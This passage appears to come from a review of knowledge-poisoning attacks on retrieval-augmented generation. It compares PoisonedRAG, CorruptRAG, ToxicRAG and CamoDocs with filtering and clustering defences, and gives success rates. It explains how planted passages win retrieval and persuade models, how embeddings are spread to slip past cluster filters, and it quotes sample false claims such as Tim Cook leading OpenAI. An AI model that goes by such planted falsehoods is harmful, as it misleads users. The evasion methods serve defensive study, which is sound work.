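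Zou and colleagues' simplest way to get a planted passage a high retrieval score was to begin it with the question itself, because the score measures similarity to the question. The rest of the passage is meant to persuade the model. For a question about who runs OpenAI, it contains the false claim that Tim Cook left Apple in 2024 to lead the company. If only one of the five retrieved passages is planted, the model has to weigh it against four genuine ones, but if all five are planted, the model receives no evidence that Sam Altman runs OpenAI.

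Zou and colleagues also tested texts designed to meet only one of the two conditions. When the planted text was just the question, the retriever always selected it, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 2–6% of the time. The false story without the question in front succeeded 100% of the time on one collection and 69% on another, where the full attack succeeded 97% of the time. An ordinary false article on the right subject may therefore meet both conditions without special preparation.

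### From five documents to one

Zou and colleagues ran their main experiments on 100 questions from each of three standard collections: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which draw on Wikipedia, and MS MARCO, which draws on web pages. They planted five passages per question and tested eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. In September 2026, Lu and colleagues published ToxicRAG, an attack that plants one document per question. The table compares the results of the two attacks.

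| Questions from | Passages in the full collection | PoisonedRAG success (five documents, full collection) | Clean passages in the ToxicRAG test | ToxicRAG success (one document) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 88–97% | 115–127 | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 93–99% | 200 | 74–80% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89–96% | 9,139 | 61–63% |

In the PoisonedRAG experiments, 89–100% of the passages the models received were poisoned. The high success rates show how easily five documents can dominate the retrieved passages. They are weaker evidence of how a model responds when it sees both the truth and a falsehood.

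Before ToxicRAG, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which also plants only one document and presents the right answer as outdated. ToxicRAG builds on this idea with a document that says people used to accept the right answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names several institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. In the *Sense and Sensibility* example, the invented event is the studio contracts, and the British Film Institute is one of the institutions. If a model learned in training that Greg Wise played the role, the document gives it a reason to discount that information.

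Lu and colleagues tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their results are hard to compare with PoisonedRAG's because their document collections were small. They added all 100 planted documents at once, so these made up nearly half of the Natural Questions sample and the retriever had few alternatives. In the larger MS MARCO sample, a planted document reached the model for only 66% of questions. The attack succeeded on 61–63% of questions, so the model must have adopted the false claim almost every time it received the relevant document. The main obstacle was getting the retriever to select that document, which would probably be harder among 8.8 million passages.

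The results also seem to vary considerably between runs. On Natural Questions, one Llama model gave the false answer 88% of the time in the main test and 71% of the time, under apparently the same settings, in a later comparison of retrievers. That 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the next best attack, which was at most 11 points.

False documents also mislead models more often when they cover the question more completely. Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?*, studied questions that require several linked facts. False evidence misled five models 85% of the time on average when it gave the kind of answer requested, named the people and things in the question, and connected them. Removing or blurring parts of the evidence lowered this rate by 16 to 21 percentage points. True evidence of the same form led to the right answer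 92% of the time, so the models' own knowledge protected them only slightly.

### Filters that look for the question

A retrieval filter checks the selected documents before the model reads them. It has only a handful to check for each question, so it can do much more work per document than a filter on training data can.

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, take a high concentration of words from the question and its answer as the mark of poison. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from one document at a time. It then calculates

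density = occurrences of question and answer words in the document ÷ number of different words in the document

and discards the document if the density is 0.2 or more. Zou and colleagues' passage about Tim Cook, with the question in front, contains 13 such occurrences and 38 different words, which gives a density of 0.34. Without the question, the figures are 7 and 36, and the density is 0.19, just below the threshold. (These are exact matches. FilterRAG also counts words with similar meanings, which could raise both densities.) Much of what the filter detects in this example is the copied question.

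With GPT-4 as the answering model, FilterRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 82–90% to 3–9%, about the same as in an unpoisoned system. Compared with the unpoisoned system, accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower with GPT-4 and 10 to 16 points lower with Llama 3. Edemacu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the filter discarding clean documents. A stricter threshold of 0.1 reduced the attack's success on MS MARCO from 9% to 5%, but also reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 84% to 62%. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines several such measurements in a trained classifier and usually lost less accuracy.

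The test was easier than real use would be. For every question, the filter received two poisoned and two clean passages, and the model needed only two passages. Edemacu and colleagues also tested only the PoisonedRAG attack, and they trained the classifier on poison that imitated it.

### Filters that look for clusters

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses close similarity between documents as a sign of poisoning. An attacker who writes several passages to support one false answer tends to produce passages with similar embeddings. TrustRAG divides the retrieved documents into two groups by their embeddings and discards a group whose members are suspiciously similar. It also compares the documents' wording to avoid discarding a clean document grouped with a poisoned one.

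In a second step, the answering model generates text about the question from its training. It compares this text with the remaining documents, sets aside those that conflict or seem irrelevant, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable. The whole process takes about twice as long as ordinary retrieval-augmented generation.

The table shows PoisonedRAG's success against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions.

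| Poisoned documents among the five retrieved | No defence | Clustering only | Clustering and the model's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Each extra poisoned document helps the attacker when there is no defence, but against TrustRAG the attack works best with a single document, which can't form a cluster. Most of the protection against that document comes from TrustRAG's second step, so it depends on the model being able to answer correctly without retrieval.

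### Where CamoDocs gets past TrustRAG

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack designed to avoid both signs of poisoning. The poisoned documents don't contain the target question. Each one combines false text with ordinary text on the same subject, and a program replaces some words in the ordinary part to move the documents' embeddings apart.

They planted ten documents per question in the full versions of the same three collections and tested 1,000 questions from each. The table gives success rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA.

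| Defence | PoisonedRAG (10 documents) | CorruptRAG (1 document) | CamoDocs (10 documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard documents that contain the question | 7.6% | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| Answer from each document separately, then vote | 55.1% | 20.4% | 59.2% |
| RobustRAG (combine keywords from separate answers) | 52.9% | 50.5% | 53.1% |
| Discard outliers in the embeddings | 61.6% | 53.2% | 76.1% |
| Language model as judge | 60.0% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
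| Rank the documents again with a second model | 61.7% | 80.5% | 61.8% |
| TrustRAG | 8.2% | 30.0% | 29.1% |

TrustRAG stopped most PoisonedRAG attacks, but CamoDocs succeeded against it more than three times as often. False text alone succeeded 8.7% of the time, and adding ordinary text and cutting both into pieces raised this only to 11.5%. Replacing words to spread the embeddings then raised it to 28.7%. The replacements also made the documents very odd to read. One mentions an "outstanding instrumental role on Snapchat County scene", which a human moderator would probably notice.

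CamoDocs was less effective on the other two collections. Against TrustRAG, it succeeded 9–11% of the time on Natural Questions and 16–21% on MS MARCO, depending on the model. Averaged over all seven defences, it did worse than PoisonedRAG on both. Jung and colleagues prove a relationship that helps to explain why. For any set of planted documents,

average squared distance from the question = average squared distance from the documents' own centre + squared distance from that centre to the question

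The last term can't be negative, so documents that are far apart must also, on average, be at least that far from the question. An attacker who spreads the documents out to avoid a cluster filter makes them harder to retrieve. How much this matters depends on how close the genuine documents are to the question.

### Votes and clusters

CorruptRAG did as well as CamoDocs against TrustRAG using a single, much simpler document. When Jung and colleagues planted ten CorruptRAG documents instead of one, the attack's success rate against TrustRAG fell from 30.0% to 8.3% because the ten documents formed a cluster.

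Voting has the opposite weakness. PoisonedRAG and CamoDocs succeeded against it more than half the time because their documents often made up the majority. CorruptRAG succeeded only 20.4% of the time because its single false document was usually outvoted. If a defender combined voting with a cluster filter, the attacker would have no obviously good number of documents to plant, but none of these studies tested this combination.

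Lu and colleagues also did not test ToxicRAG against any defence. Because the attack uses only one document, a filter that looks for clusters would not detect it. Protection would have to come from voting, the model's own knowledge or a check of the source.

### Accuracy on clean questions

Retrieval filters can reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. Discarding documents that contain the question reduces it the least of these defences. Accuracy fell by less than 1 point on HotpotQA and Natural Questions and by about 3 points on MS MARCO, since genuine pages seldom repeat a user's question word for word.

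Voting can reduce accuracy far more. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of TrustRAG and other defenses, RobustRAG lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on clean HotpotQA questions from 82% to 54%. Many of these questions require facts from two documents, and a model that reads each document separately can't combine them.

Zhou and colleagues report that with TrustRAG, accuracy on clean questions stayed the same or rose, in one case from 71% to 82%. But the questions were old, and the models knew many of the answers without any documents. Jung and colleagues repeated the test on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model could have learned about in training. TrustRAG discarded 91% of the retrieved articles, although none were poisoned, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% measured with no documents. Jung and colleagues tried ten similarity thresholds, and accuracy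 never exceeded 12.6%.

NeoQA contains only 1,440 articles about a few fictional storylines, so the five articles retrieved for a question probably resemble each other more than web pages usually do. But the problem isn't limited to NeoQA, because genuine reports of the same event also form a cluster, and if the event is recent, the model has no knowledge of its own to confirm them. TrustRAG therefore works best on questions where the model needs retrieval least.

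### The size of the answering model

These experiments don't show that larger models generally resist poisoned documents better. PoisonedRAG succeeded about equally often against Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and PaLM 2, which Zou and colleagues list at 540 billion. But the attack succeeded about 90% of the time or more, and the context consisted almost entirely of poisoned text, so any difference between the models would have been hard to detect.

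Chang and colleagues obtained lower success rates with the same attack, so their results are more informative. The attack succeeded 62% of the time against a 13-billion-parameter model, 73% against a 32-billion-parameter model and 60% against a 70-billion-parameter model. The rate was lowest against GPT-4, at 49%. These models come from different developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but it shows no sign of a steady trend.

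A stronger model may resist poisoning better when genuine documents remain in the context. When Zhou and colleagues planted only one PoisonedRAG document per question, the attack succeeded 70–81% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 43–68% against a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, and 24–48% against GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and better training or wider knowledge could equally explain its resistance. This advantage may not hold when an attacker plants more documents. With ten CamoDocs documents per question on HotpotQA, the average success rate across the seven defences was 62% for GPT-5.4-mini and 55% for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 61–63% for the three open-weight models. Both commercial models are small versions, much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

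### Compared with poisoned training data

Poisoning a document collection can take effect as soon as the retriever indexes the planted document. A single document can be enough, compared with 250 in the pretraining attack by Souly and colleagues. Clean documents on other subjects don't weaken the attack, because the planted document competes only with the few that best match the question.

However, each planted document targets only one question, so changing the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions would take about 1,000 documents. Trained-in poison can spread further, as with the models that praised anything mentioning James Bond. But the attacker doesn't need to predict a user's exact words. When Jung and colleagues put a paraphrase of the question in the PoisonedRAG documents instead of its exact wording, the attack worked about as well against the six defences they left unchanged.

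All of these experiments also assume that the attacker can add documents to the collection, which is easy with a public wiki and much harder with a hospital's internal guidelines. The retrievers in these experiments ranked documents only by their text. A web search engine can also use a site's reputation, which may keep a new page out of the top five.

Deleting the poisoned document ends the attack, but the operator has to find it first. If the system records which documents it retrieves, the operator can narrow the search to a handful for each wrong answer. Nobody can trace a fact stored across billions of parameters this way.
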